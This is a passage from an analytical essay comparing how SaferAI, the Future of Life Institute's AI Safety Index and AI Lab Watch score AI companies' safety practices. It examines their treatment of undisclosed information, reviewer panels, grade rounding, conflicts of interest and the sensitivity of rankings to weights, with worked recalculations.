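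This is persuasive for a risk tolerance or the name of a responsible executive, which a company can publish at little risk to safety. It is less persuasive for security, because a detailed description of a company's defences could help an attacker. SaferAI's wording also blurs the difference between promises and practice. SaferAI reserves its higher marks for "thorough" or "mature" implementation, but its researchers see only what the company has written.

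The rule does not apply to companies without a framework. Six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai, promised at the Seoul summit to publish one but had not done so when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. These six receive no score, while Cohere, which published a framework, ranks last. A company can therefore avoid a low score from SaferAI by not publishing a framework.

FLI does grade companies that publish no framework. On Safety Frameworks, it gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F. It gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for having dedicated safety teams. Grading these companies is better than not grading them, since readers can at least see that they have fallen short.

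FLI has no general rule for scoring silence. It says it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. It responded mainly by choosing indicators for which public evidence shows meaningful differences between companies. It leaves the remaining gaps to its reviewers, who do not always agree. FLI found no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others noted the absence of reported incidents. All three companies still got an F for Governance and Accountability.

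Silence similarly counted against xAI. FLI reported no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team and advised it to build one. Such a team might exist without outsiders knowing, but xAI did not answer FLI's survey questions on safety practices and teams.

Silence about harm, by contrast, can help a company. FLI's reviewers can mark a company down for an incident that a journalist, a court or the company itself has made public, but not for one that nobody has disclosed. FLI also has to assume that official company reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation, so a false claim gets the same credit as a true one until someone exposes it.

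Stein-Perlman asked companies questions directly and gave little credit for claims they would not explain. *Questions for labs* lists what he had asked several companies a week earlier, including many questions about safety practices on which he could find no public information. He had received almost no answers by the time he published it. He was more critical when companies took credit for something while withholding the details. His main example was Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. He thought the trust got too much credit because, as far as the public knew, Google and Amazon could abolish it at will.

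One reader objected that a company would need to consult its lawyers before answering some of the questions, such as what Anthropic owes its shareholders. Stein-Perlman said he was not trying to shame anyone for failing to reply within a week. An Anthropic employee later sent him corrections and some unpublished information, which led him to raise the company's score from 45 to 48, though it had not changed any safety practice. No other company had sent him substantive corrections.

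### Two developers with opposite habits

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have similar models. Alder keeps its model weights on isolated machines, gives only a few employees access to them, and hires skilled hackers to test its defences, but publishes none of this. Birch's safety framework includes a detailed security plan with the same measures and a promise of outside checks, but Birch has not carried out any of the plan, so its weights would be much easier to steal.

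SaferAI would rate Birch far higher than Alder, which would get 0% on all five criteria that deal directly with containment. Birch could score well for setting a standard and describing its measures precisely, and could earn some credit for promising outside verification. It would score lower on proof that the measures suffice, since it has nothing to test.

Birch would probably outscore Alder with FLI too, but by a smaller margin. FLI has no indicator for the security of model weights, so the difference would show mainly in the Safety Frameworks domain, where reviewers could credit Birch for its plan. Alder might describe its defences in its answers to FLI's survey, but FLI could not check the description. If a journalist or former employee revealed that Birch had never carried out its plan, FLI's reviewers could lower Birch's score, but SaferAI would not unless Birch also changed its framework.

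On AI Lab Watch, both developers would score close to zero for security, where no real company got more than 5%. Birch might get a few points for having a plan. Alder would get little or nothing, because Stein-Perlman could not give credit for measures he did not know about.

So none of the raters would put Alder ahead. To do so, they would need evidence from Alder, which it could provide without publishing its defences in detail. For example, it could hire an independent auditor and publish the general findings. Stelling and colleagues say that outside audits can provide accountability even without firm public promises, and some of their criteria reward such audits. But Alder would have to describe the audit in its framework, because SaferAI's researchers would not look for it anywhere else.

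### The briefing on Chinese regulation

Raters may also misread silence when companies operate under different laws. Many of FLI's indicators concern documents that American and European companies publish voluntarily. Chinese companies operate more under binding rules, which require them to register algorithms, assess security before release and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. FLI suggests this difference in regulation may partly explain why Chinese developers make fewer voluntary safety commitments.

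FLI briefs its reviewers on Chinese law, explaining which rules are binding, which technical standards companies follow in practice, and which drafts and policy documents indicate what the government may require next. It applies this to each domain but does not tell reviewers how much credit to give. FLI admits that it is hard to say whether a company is more likely to keep its own voluntary promise or to follow a draft law.

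The briefing gives reviewers little reason to raise grades on severe risks. FLI found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI. Rules in Shanghai and Shenzhen require companies to assess high-risk systems in advance, but do not apply directly to Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. National incident-reporting rules mainly concern unlawful content. All three companies got an F for Risk Assessment and Existential Safety.

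FLI said that the Chinese developers' ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment, which suggests that reviewers gave some credit for the law. But a reviewer who knows that a company must carry out a security assessment cannot judge the quality of that assessment without seeing it. The briefing can correct a false impression that Chinese developers face no obligations, but it does not supply the missing evidence about what they have done.

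In 2026 FLI also gave reviewers a summary of relevant state laws in California, New York and Illinois, alongside the EU's Code of Practice. SaferAI's paper includes no Chinese companies, so it avoids the problem of comparing them with Western ones. Stein-Perlman scored DeepSeek against the same list as the American companies and gave it 1%.

### Evidence cut-offs

Two raters can also disagree because they read different versions of a company's policy. Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy a score of 34%. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 after their assessment closed. When they revised the paper in 2026, they noted the new version but did not score it.

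FLI and SaferAI graded substantially different versions of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI applied its criterion on rules for pausing to version 2.2, which still included the original commitment to pause. GovAI explains that, for version 3.0, Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what all leading developers do, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down. FLI's reviewers graded this later version and objected that Anthropic now promises only to consider a pause, depending on its competitors.

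SaferAI would not necessarily give the new policy a lower total. According to Anthropic (2026), version 3.2 allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. SaferAI might deduct marks for the weaker pause but add some for this under governance. Google DeepMind and Meta also updated their frameworks in April 2026, after SaferAI's paper first appeared. The frameworks FLI used for OpenAI and xAI date from 2025, so both raters probably graded the same text for them.

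Even a rater with a later cut-off may not use the latest document. FLI set its cut-off at 3 June 2026 but gave its reviewers version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, dated 29 April. Anthropic had issued version 3.3 on 26 May, with a revised threshold for help in making new chemical and biological weapons. The change may not have affected the grade, but it concerned one of the most serious risks in the policy.

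FLI's report can also make its grades seem more current than they are. It came out in July, and its introduction mentions Sol, a model OpenAI previewed on 26 June. The reviewers had received their evidence more than three weeks earlier.

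## Who gives the marks, and on what scale

SaferAI's own researchers use a checklist to turn evidence into marks. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) leaves the marking to seven outside experts, who use their own judgement. On AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman scored every company himself.

### SaferAI's checklist and seven-step scale

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of SaferAI's paper, has a checklist for each of its 65 criteria, listing what a company's safety framework should contain. A researcher compares the framework with the checklist and picks one of seven scores.

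| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0% | The framework does not mention the subject |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Partly addressed, with sparse detail |
| 50% | Moderately addressed: a structured approach with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive, including unusual cases |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

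The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers think that distinguishing no mention from a bare mention takes more precision than distinguishing two middling answers. But graders are also likely to disagree about middling answers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between 25% and 50% is not always clear, and choosing one mark over the other changes the score by 25 points.

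Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider". On some criteria a company can earn full marks in either of two ways, for example by rigorously evaluating its own models or by having outsiders do it.

One researcher first scored the 45 criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risk, and another scored the 20 on governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team kept revising until few disagreements remained. If a company updated its framework in the meantime, they rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores again. Their explanations total more than 100,000 words.

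Because the same person first scored all twelve companies on a given criterion, a strict or lenient scorer should affect them about equally. Comparisons between governance and the other three dimensions are less secure. A hypothetical company that combined every company's best provisions would score 75% on governance, but between 39% and 54% on the other dimensions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance practices may be easier to borrow from older industries. A more generous first scorer could also have contributed to the gap, but there is no sign of general leniency, since the median governance score is 20%, about the same as for risk treatment.

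### Two criteria, from wording to score

Some criteria are fairly easy to score, such as whether the company has "an executive risk officer with sufficient resources". Anthropic got 75% because its framework documents a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 got 25% because their frameworks mention a related role without describing it fully. The other eight companies got 0%. Another reader of the same frameworks would probably put the companies in the same order.

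The criterion on stating a risk tolerance in words leaves more room for interpretation. Under its checklist, the framework must clearly and explicitly state the most risk the company will accept in each area of danger. A company can express the limit as economic damage for cyberattacks or as a number of deaths for biological weapons, but describing a scenario is also enough. Meta got 75%, the highest of the twelve, and Google DeepMind got 10%.

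In its framework, Meta names specific outcomes it treats as catastrophic, such as a fully automated attack that takes over a large company's network despite up-to-date defences. It also describes how the attack might happen and what a model would have to be able to do. This seems to be the kind of scenario the checklist allows. Comparing the two companies overall, Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with more explicit commitments to risk modelling and find that Google DeepMind relies more on phrases that keep its options open, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

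A stricter grader could still object to Meta's 75%. SaferAI defines a risk tolerance as both likelihood and severity, and the scenario describes a harm without giving the maximum likelihood Meta would accept. But SaferAI grades likelihood in a separate criterion, on which Meta got 10%, so 75% for the words alone is defensible, though 50% would be too.

Such choices can affect the ranking. Under SaferAI's weights, the 65-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind on this criterion amounts to about 1.5 points in the total score, which is more than Meta's overall lead of one point (21% to 20%). Readers who disagree with either score can look up the published reasoning behind it.

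### FLI's seven reviewers

The Future of Life Institute chose its reviewers for their expertise in different fields. Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj are academics who work on machine learning and its safety. Russell, who is at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Robert Trager directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Yi Zeng is the founding dean of an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

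FLI assigns each reviewer the domains that suit their expertise and sends them the evidence. The reviewers give every company a letter grade from A+ to F in each of their assigned domains, and can add brief reasons. FLI gives them a grading scale based on absolute standards, so all nine companies could in principle fail, but does not tell them how to weight the indicators within a domain. FLI averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get each company's overall score.

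This makes good use of expertise, because a specialist can notice that a test for dangerous capabilities was badly designed even if the company's report covers everything a checklist would require. Reviewers also have more room than SaferAI's method allows to argue about safety strategy. One reviewer, for example, argued at length against relying mainly on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, objecting among other things that detecting a problem does not prevent it and that studying a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it.

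FLI acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them weight indicators themselves makes it harder to apply the same standard throughout. Because different people grade different domains, one severe reviewer could also make a whole domain look worse. FLI calls Existential Safety the weakest domain across the industry. It probably is, since reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies, but part of the gap could come from who graded it. Comparing companies within a domain is therefore safer than comparing one domain with another.

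FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. It publishes an average letter grade for each domain, along with a selection of unattributed reviewer remarks. In Risk Assessment, for example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, but FLI says that OpenAI leads. Two reviewers praised OpenAI for the breadth of risks it covered, and another praised Anthropic's tests for autonomous research and scheming. The results omit the numerical domain scores, so readers cannot tell how large OpenAI's lead is.

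Confidentiality may make it easier for academics to grade harshly without damaging their relations with companies. But FLI could keep that benefit and still publish the highest and lowest grade each company received in a domain, without naming the graders.

### How FLI turns scores into letters

FLI uses the American grade point system, in which an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7, and so on down to 0 for an F. An average usually falls between two of these values. FLI calls the values "grade boundaries", which suggests that a company must reach a value to earn its letter. The table compares both this rule and rounding to the nearest value with the July 2026 results.

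| Company | Score | Letter at the boundary below | Letter with the nearest value | Letter in FLI's results table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ (2.3) | B- (2.7) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ (1.3) | D+ (1.3) | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) | D- |
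| xAI | 0.65 | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F (0) | D- (0.7) | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F (0) | F (0) | F |

Rounding down gives the right letter grade for all nine companies. Rounding to the nearest value would raise six of the grades by one step, including Anthropic's to a B-.

The text of FLI's results section gives OpenAI a C+ for the same 2.28, but the results tables give it a C and mark it as down from a C+ in the previous edition. The C+ in the text is therefore probably a mistake.

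FLI seems to round the domain grades down too. Anthropic's six domain letters, converted back into numbers, average 2.55, below its published score of 2.66. Every other company's average also falls short, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai). Rounding to the nearest grade would probably have put some averages above the published scores.

Rounding down has its largest effect at the bottom of the scale, because an F covers every score from 0 up to 0.7, roughly twice the range of any other letter. xAI scored about twice as much as Mistral, but both got an F.

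The two-decimal scores can mislead in the opposite way, by making tiny differences look meaningful. Z.ai finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could close that gap by raising Alibaba Cloud's grade there from a D- to a D.

### One author's judgement

Stein-Perlman gave each company a percentage on every criterion and combined these into category scores and a total. In July 2025 the totals ranged from 27% for Anthropic to 1% for DeepSeek. On AI Lab Watch he described the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". Visitors could click on any score to see the information behind it.

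A single scorer helps with consistency, since nobody else can apply a different standard. But Stein-Perlman had no colleague to catch his mistakes or question his assumptions before he published, so he depended on readers to do so afterwards.

Some did so under his launch post, *Introducing AI Lab Watch*. One reader complained that the scorecard gave OpenAI no credit for its huge commitment of 20% of its computing power to research on controlling very capable AI. Stein-Perlman replied that OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. The industry's use of computing power was growing exponentially, so that amount could be quite small by 2027.

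In the same discussion, a reader suggested that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic. Stein-Perlman agreed, but said he could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would show it. Another comment mentioned that Google reliably used physical security keys for logging in and some other companies did not, though its author was unsure what a good checklist would look like. So the 2024 scorecard did not reflect Stein-Perlman's own view of Google's security. Raters who stick to objective criteria may have to publish scores that seem wrong, but adjusting scores to fit an impression gives outsiders less to check.

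### Whether different graders would agree

The usual way to test a grading method is to have two people score the same material separately and report how closely they agree. None of the three raters gives such a figure when describing its method.

SaferAI comes closest, because four people worked on the scores. However, the two reviewers started from their colleagues' marks, which could have influenced their own. Stelling and colleagues say they continued until disagreements were minimal, but another team using the same checklists might reach a different consensus. They describe the scores as peer-reviewed, though the reviewers were the paper's own authors. An outside group could test the method with little work by rescoring a random sample of the 780 judgements before looking at the published scores.

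Where several reviewers graded the same domain, FLI already has several grades for each company, so it could report how far apart they were without any new work. This would distinguish a C that every reviewer gave from a C that averages an A and an F.

Stein-Perlman had no second set of scores to compare with his own. Someone else could have scored the companies from the information on his site, but they would also have needed to know what he expected for each percentage.

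SaferAI's scores are the easiest of the three to check and probably the most consistent. FLI's reviewers are better placed to judge technical work that no checklist covers, but readers have to trust them more.

### The raters' interests

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on the issues it grades. On its home page, it lists the index among its recent projects, next to the Pro-Human AI Declaration and a campaign called Protect What's Human. Low grades support its argument that companies cannot regulate themselves.

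FLI's main safeguard is to leave the grading to outsiders, whom it says it selected partly for their "absence of conflicts of interest". It also says it used the same search procedures and standards of evidence for every company. But FLI does not explain what it counts as a conflict. Revanur's group campaigns for AI regulation, and one of the indicators is how companies respond to proposed AI laws. Trager regularly advises industry leaders, according to his biography in the report, which does not name them. Neither fact shows that a reviewer graded unfairly. But FLI's staff still choose the indicators, collect the evidence and select which of the reviewers' comments to publish, so the panel only partly separates the grades from FLI's campaigning.

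This interest probably affects the general level of the grades more than the companies' ranking, because a panel that worries about advanced AI may grade every developer harshly. But a company that lobbies against laws FLI and its reviewers support could rank lower as a result.

SaferAI has a more specific conflict of interest. It helped G42 write its safety framework, then ranked it third of twelve, with a score of 24%, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in two footnotes, but say only that SaferAI "contributed to the process". The newspaper Aletihad reported that METR also supported the work, and that both organisations helped shape the framework's governance and risk mitigation strategies.

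G42 did best in governance, where its score of 38% was second only to Anthropic's. It scored 90% for having a risk committee of managers that meets regularly, while no other company got more than 25%. It also got 90% for involving external auditors, the highest score on that criterion. These two scores contribute about 3.7 points to G42's total, more than its three-point lead over fourth-placed Meta.

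SaferAI's advice may have led G42 to include things that SaferAI's criteria reward. This is a more likely explanation for G42's high rank than generosity by the researchers towards a framework they had worked on, because they gave G42 0% for naming the people responsible for each risk, 0% for board oversight and only 25% for internal audit. If so, the marks may be accurate, but the high rank is weaker evidence of G42's safety than of how closely it followed the rater's advice.

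Readers can allow for this because it is disclosed, and they can check G42's scores against the published reasoning. SaferAI could also have asked someone outside the organisation to score G42, but the paper describes no separate procedure for that company. FLI and AI Lab Watch do not cover G42, so neither provides a second opinion.

In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman described his project as "unincorporated, unfunded" and unaffiliated with any organisation, and said that the friends who had advised him did not necessarily endorse it. He therefore had none of the institutional interests that complicate the other two schemes, but he also had no colleagues to take over when he stopped. He was already looking for an institutional home for the project when he launched it.

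Readers do not always know who is behind a rating, even when its author identifies himself. One commenter on the 2025 version had thought that Stein-Perlman and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, were the same person, and had been puzzled that someone at Anthropic was running a website that compared AI companies.

### Whether to show the numbers at all

Stein-Perlman (2025) announced the rebuilt site in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site then had so many numbers, since its presentation seemed to focus on the scores.

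Stein-Perlman answered that the numbers were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. He thought they conveyed a lot of real information, and he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. A user called habryka, who had helped design the site, added that readers could use the numbers to decide where to start in what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose. They could look first at the categories where companies differed most, or where scores were especially high or low.

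Another commenter, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's position but wanted the percentages removed, because he thought it silly to base a score on guesswork. When other users disagreed, he asked them what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% meant, and nobody in the thread answered.

Lindström's question is a good test of all three schemes. SaferAI can answer it for a single criterion because it defines each of its seven steps in words, but a total of 34% is harder to interpret. FLI's letter grades are familiar from school, and its reviewers have a written standard for them. On AI Lab Watch, 100% presumably meant that a company was doing everything Stein-Perlman asked for, but readers could not tell what separated Google DeepMind's 5% for security from Anthropic's 3%.

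There is still a strong case for some kind of score, because few people will read hundreds of separate explanations to find the important differences. But habryka's argument does not require percentages. Four or five labelled levels, from "almost nothing" to "most of what is needed", would direct readers to the same differences without implying that one person can distinguish 3% from 5%.

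## How the weights work and how much they matter

A rater who has scored every item still has to decide how much each one counts. All three raters combine their scores with a weighted average:

total = (w₁ × s₁) + (w₂ × s₂) + … + (wₙ × sₙ)

Each s is an item's score, each w is that item's weight, and the weights add up to 100%. A company that scores 80% on an item with a weight of 10% gains 8 points from it. When items are grouped, an item's share of the total is its weight within the group multiplied by the group's weight, so an item that makes up half of a group with a weight of 10% counts for 5% of the total.

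### The weights and the reasons for them

Stelling and colleagues give SaferAI's four dimensions 25% each and divide every dimension further.

| Dimension (25% each) | Group | Weight within the dimension | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks | 40% | 10% |
| | Unknown risks | 20% | 5% |
| | Risk modelling | 40% | 10% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance | 35% | 8.75% |
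| | Thresholds | 65% | 16.25% |
| Risk treatment | Protections | 50% | 12.5% |
| | Monitoring | 50% | 12.5% |
| Risk governance | Decisions | 25% | 6.25% |
| | Advice and challenge | 20% | 5% |
| | Audit | 20% | 5% |
| | Oversight | 20% | 5% |
| | Culture | 10% | 2.5% |
| | Transparency | 5% | 1.25% |

SaferAI says it weighted each criterion by its own assessment of how important that criterion is for effective risk management. In describing its method, it does not explain why it gives the four dimensions equal weight or why it gives audit twice the weight of culture.

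The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally and gives no reason for doing so. It does explain why it lets its expert reviewers set the weights within each domain, saying it wants them to emphasise whatever they consider most critical.

AI Lab Watch's seven categories had weights of 27% (risk assessment), 21% (scheming), 14% (safety research), 12% (misuse), 12% (security), 8% (information sharing) and 6% (planning). Stein-Perlman based each weight on how important the category currently was for safety and how much signal its criteria captured. The second factor is reasonable, since a category with poor evidence adds mostly noise to a total, but he published only the combined weight. Security may have got 12% because he thought it less important than scheming, or because outsiders can see so little of it. A reader with better evidence about security would therefore not know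 how far to raise its weight.

### When SaferAI takes the higher of two scores

SaferAI departs from plain averaging where a company can reach the same aim by two routes. For safeguards against misuse, a company can define its measures precisely and prove that they suffice, or it can have outsiders verify them. The score is whichever route gives more:

score = the higher of (0.6 × precision + 0.4 × proof) and (outside verification)

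Anthropic got 50% for precision, 25% for proof and 10% for outside verification. The first route gives 40% and the second 10%, so its score is 40%. SaferAI treats security measures the same way.

The rule makes sense if strong outside checks can replace a detailed public description. It also means a weak promise of outside checks adds nothing. OpenAI got 25% for outside verification of its safeguards and 25% for outside verification of its security, but its total would have been the same with 0% on both. None of the twelve companies gained from outside verification in either group, because the first route always gave at least as much. A company that has described its measures in moderate detail would need a much firmer commitment to outside verification to raise its total.

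### Recomputing Anthropic's three totals

Anthropic leads all three schemes, and anyone can check its totals from the published parts.

The AI Lab Watch total is the easiest to recalculate. The last column shows the largest difference that each category made between any two companies' totals in July 2025.

| Category | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points in Anthropic's total | Largest difference between two companies |
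|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 11.88 | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 9.52 | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 0.84 | 1.56 |
| Total | 100% | | 27.47 | |

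The sum rounds to the published 27%. The same calculation reproduces the published totals for five of the other six companies. DeepSeek's calculated total is 1.5%, while the published figure is 1%. Rounding in the category scores could explain the difference.

For SaferAI, Anthropic's dimension scores are 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance. Their average is 34.25%, which gives the published 34%. (The paper's appendix prints the same four scores beside a total of 35%. For several other companies the dimension scores in the appendix also differ slightly from those in the main results, which matters for one of the tests below.)

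Readers can reproduce all three of Anthropic's overall scores except FLI's 2.66. The letter grades FLI published for Anthropic average 2.55, because FLI seems to round each domain average down to a letter for display but calculate the overall score from the unrounded averages.

Earlier editions fit this explanation. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) gave Anthropic letter grades that average 2.50 and an overall score of 2.67. FLI's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave it letter grades that average 2.57 and an overall score of 2.64. Across the three editions, the letter grades average less than the published overall score in 23 of 24 cases. The exception is DeepSeek in July 2025, with an average of 0.38 and a score of 0.37, so FLI may have rounded at least one of those grades up. Publishing the domain scores to two decimals, as FLI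 already does for the overall scores, would show whether the explanation is correct.

### How much a single item carries

Multiplying the weights down from the top gives each item's share of the total. A few of SaferAI's criteria show the range.

| Criterion | Calculation | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Covering the main known risks | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% |
| Justifying which risks it leaves out | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% |
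| Rule for pausing if protections fall short | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25% |
| External audit | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Risk tolerance wholly in numbers | 25% × 35% × 80% × 33.3% | 2.33% |
| Executive risk officer | 25% × 20% × 16.7% | 0.83% |
| Leaving outside evaluators free to report | 25% × 50% × 10% × 15% | 0.19% |

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), a sheet that reproduces SaferAI's governance scores of July 2025, rounds the risk officer's weight within its group to 17%. That makes its share of the total score 0.85%, which is small either way. FLI has advised Google DeepMind to create such a post. If the company did so and matched Anthropic's 75% on the criterion, its SaferAI total would rise by about 0.6 points, less than its gap to Meta.

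Some of these weights are hard to defend. A company can gain more points by explaining which risks it leaves out than by promising to pause when its protections are inadequate. Coverage of known risks has almost 27 times the weight of a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, even though outside evaluation is of little use if the developer can suppress the findings. All twelve companies scored 0% on the non-interference criterion. Meeting it perfectly would add less than a fifth of a point to a company's score, which would often disappear in rounding.

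These oddities probably arise because SaferAI built the scheme from the top down, so a criterion's share depends partly on how many others are in its group. The 9 criteria in risk identification carry 2.8% each on average, while the 20 in governance carry 1.25% each. Each group's weight may look sensible on its own, but the researchers would have to multiply the weights together to notice that a pause counts for less than an explanation of exclusions.

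FLI's index has the same feature, though readers can only guess at each indicator's share of the total. If graders weight the indicators in a domain evenly, each of the four in Existential Safety would carry 1/24 of the total (4.2%), and each of the ten in Information Sharing would carry 1/60 (1.7%). A company's strategy for existential risk would then count two and a half times as much as whether it publishes its system prompts, which seems defensible.

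Other results look less deliberate. The three whistleblowing indicators would together carry 12.5% of the total, because their domain has only one other indicator. Dangerous capability evaluations, the tests at the centre of most safety frameworks, would carry 2.8%. Few specialists would say whistleblowing matters more than four times as much as these evaluations. FLI's reviewers may correct for this informally, but nobody outside the panel knows whether they do.

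Adding an indicator also reduces the weight of the others in its domain. Current Harms had seven indicators in December 2025 and has nine now. With even weighting, the two additions cut each of the original seven from 2.4% of the total to 1.9%. Current Harms, like every other domain, still counts for a sixth of the total, and adding more indicators would not change that.

FLI does not say how many reviewers graded each domain. If three did, each reviewer's grade would make up 1/18 of a company's overall score, more than any single indicator would under even weighting.

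### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

A category separates companies only if their scores in it differ. On AI Lab Watch, scheming had the second-largest weight, but every company scored between 2% and 8%, so it could add at most 1.26 points to the gap between two companies' total scores. Safety research had two thirds of that weight but could add up to 9.52 points. Anthropic got 78% of its total score from risk assessment and safety research, which together had 41% of the weight.

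Stein-Perlman's four categories on preparation (scheming, misuse, security and planning) had 51% of the weight but supplied only 3.3 of Anthropic's 27.5 points. On those four alone, Google DeepMind would score 8.5% and Anthropic 6.4%. Both scores are very low, and a two-point gap means little when the scores are such judgement calls. Anthropic's overall lead comes from testing, publishing and sharing information, not from better preparation for dangerous future models.

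SaferAI's four dimensions also differ in influence, although they have equal weight. Governance scores run from 7% to 49%, a gap that makes a difference of 10.5 points in the total. Risk analysis scores run only from 5% to 28%, which makes a difference of 5.75 points. Because all twelve companies do badly at risk analysis, it separates them the least, even though it includes risk tolerance, which SaferAI once put at the centre of its method.

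SaferAI is right not to correct for this by rescaling each dimension so that the best company gets 100% and the worst 0%. Rescaling would equalise the influence of the four dimensions, but the scores would no longer show how well each company did in absolute terms. A company that did slightly less badly than its rivals on risk analysis would appear to have mastered it. SaferAI could, however, state plainly which dimensions most affect the ranking.

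### What happens when the weights change

All of the weights involve judgement, so a company's rank deserves more trust if it stays the same under other reasonable weights. SaferAI's main results for four companies allow a simple test of this.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Published weights | Treatment 40%, others 20% | Governance left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
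| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34.3% | 35.6% | 29.3% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 32.7% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21.3% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20.3% | 21.6% | 23.3% |

Meta's published lead over Google DeepMind is only one point. Treatment arguably deserves more weight than the other categories, since it covers what a company does to keep its models secure and prevent misuse. With treatment weighted at 40% and each of the others at 20%, Google DeepMind leads by 21.6% to 21.0%. It moves ahead of Meta once treatment's weight passes about 34%.

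The result is different with the appendix scores, which give Meta 30% for risk analysis instead of 27%, and Google DeepMind 18% for risk analysis and 12% for governance. With risk treatment weighted at 40%, Meta still leads by 21.6% to 21.2%, and Google DeepMind overtakes it only when that weight exceeds about 43%. The discrepancy between two tables in the same paper therefore matters as much here as a large change in the weights, and it would be unwise to draw conclusions from Meta's lead.

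First place is almost as sensitive to the weights. OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on identification and analysis, while Anthropic scores higher on treatment and, by a much wider margin, on governance. OpenAI would come first if the weight on governance fell from 25% to below about 19% and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally. The appendix scores give the same threshold. Leaving governance out, as SaferAI did in 2024, would put OpenAI ahead by more than three points and drop G42 from third place to fifth. There are good reasons to include governance, and weighting each dimension by its number of criteria would widen Anthropic's lead. But the claim that Anthropic has the best safety framework depends on how much a reader cares about committees, audits and oversight.

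The top of AI Lab Watch's ranking depends much less on the weights. With equal weights for all seven categories, Anthropic gets 25.6%, Google DeepMind 20.1% and OpenAI 15.4%, which is the published order. Meta and xAI, however, tie at 4.4%. Meta's published lead over xAI comes from one category, safety research, where Meta scored 28% and xAI scored zero. Dropping that category and rescaling the other published weights gives xAI 3.4% and Meta 0.8%, just below Microsoft's 0.9%.

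A company's published research can help every developer, including its competitors, but it makes the company's own models safer only if the company uses it. A reader who wants to know how much a company contributes to the field has reason to keep the research category, while someone deciding which developer's models to trust has more reason to leave it out. Leaving it out also shrinks Google DeepMind's lead over OpenAI from 3.6 points to 1.1.

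The order of FLI's top three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, would stay the same under almost any domain weights. Anthropic leads in five of the six domains, so OpenAI could overtake it only if Risk Assessment, where OpenAI is narrowly ahead, made up nearly all of the weight. OpenAI's letter grade is also at least as high as Google DeepMind's in every domain. Different weights could still raise or lower the overall grades. If Existential Safety counted for half and the other five domains for 10% each, the average of Anthropic's letter grades would fall from 2.55 to 2.05, which is close to the bottom of the range for a C.

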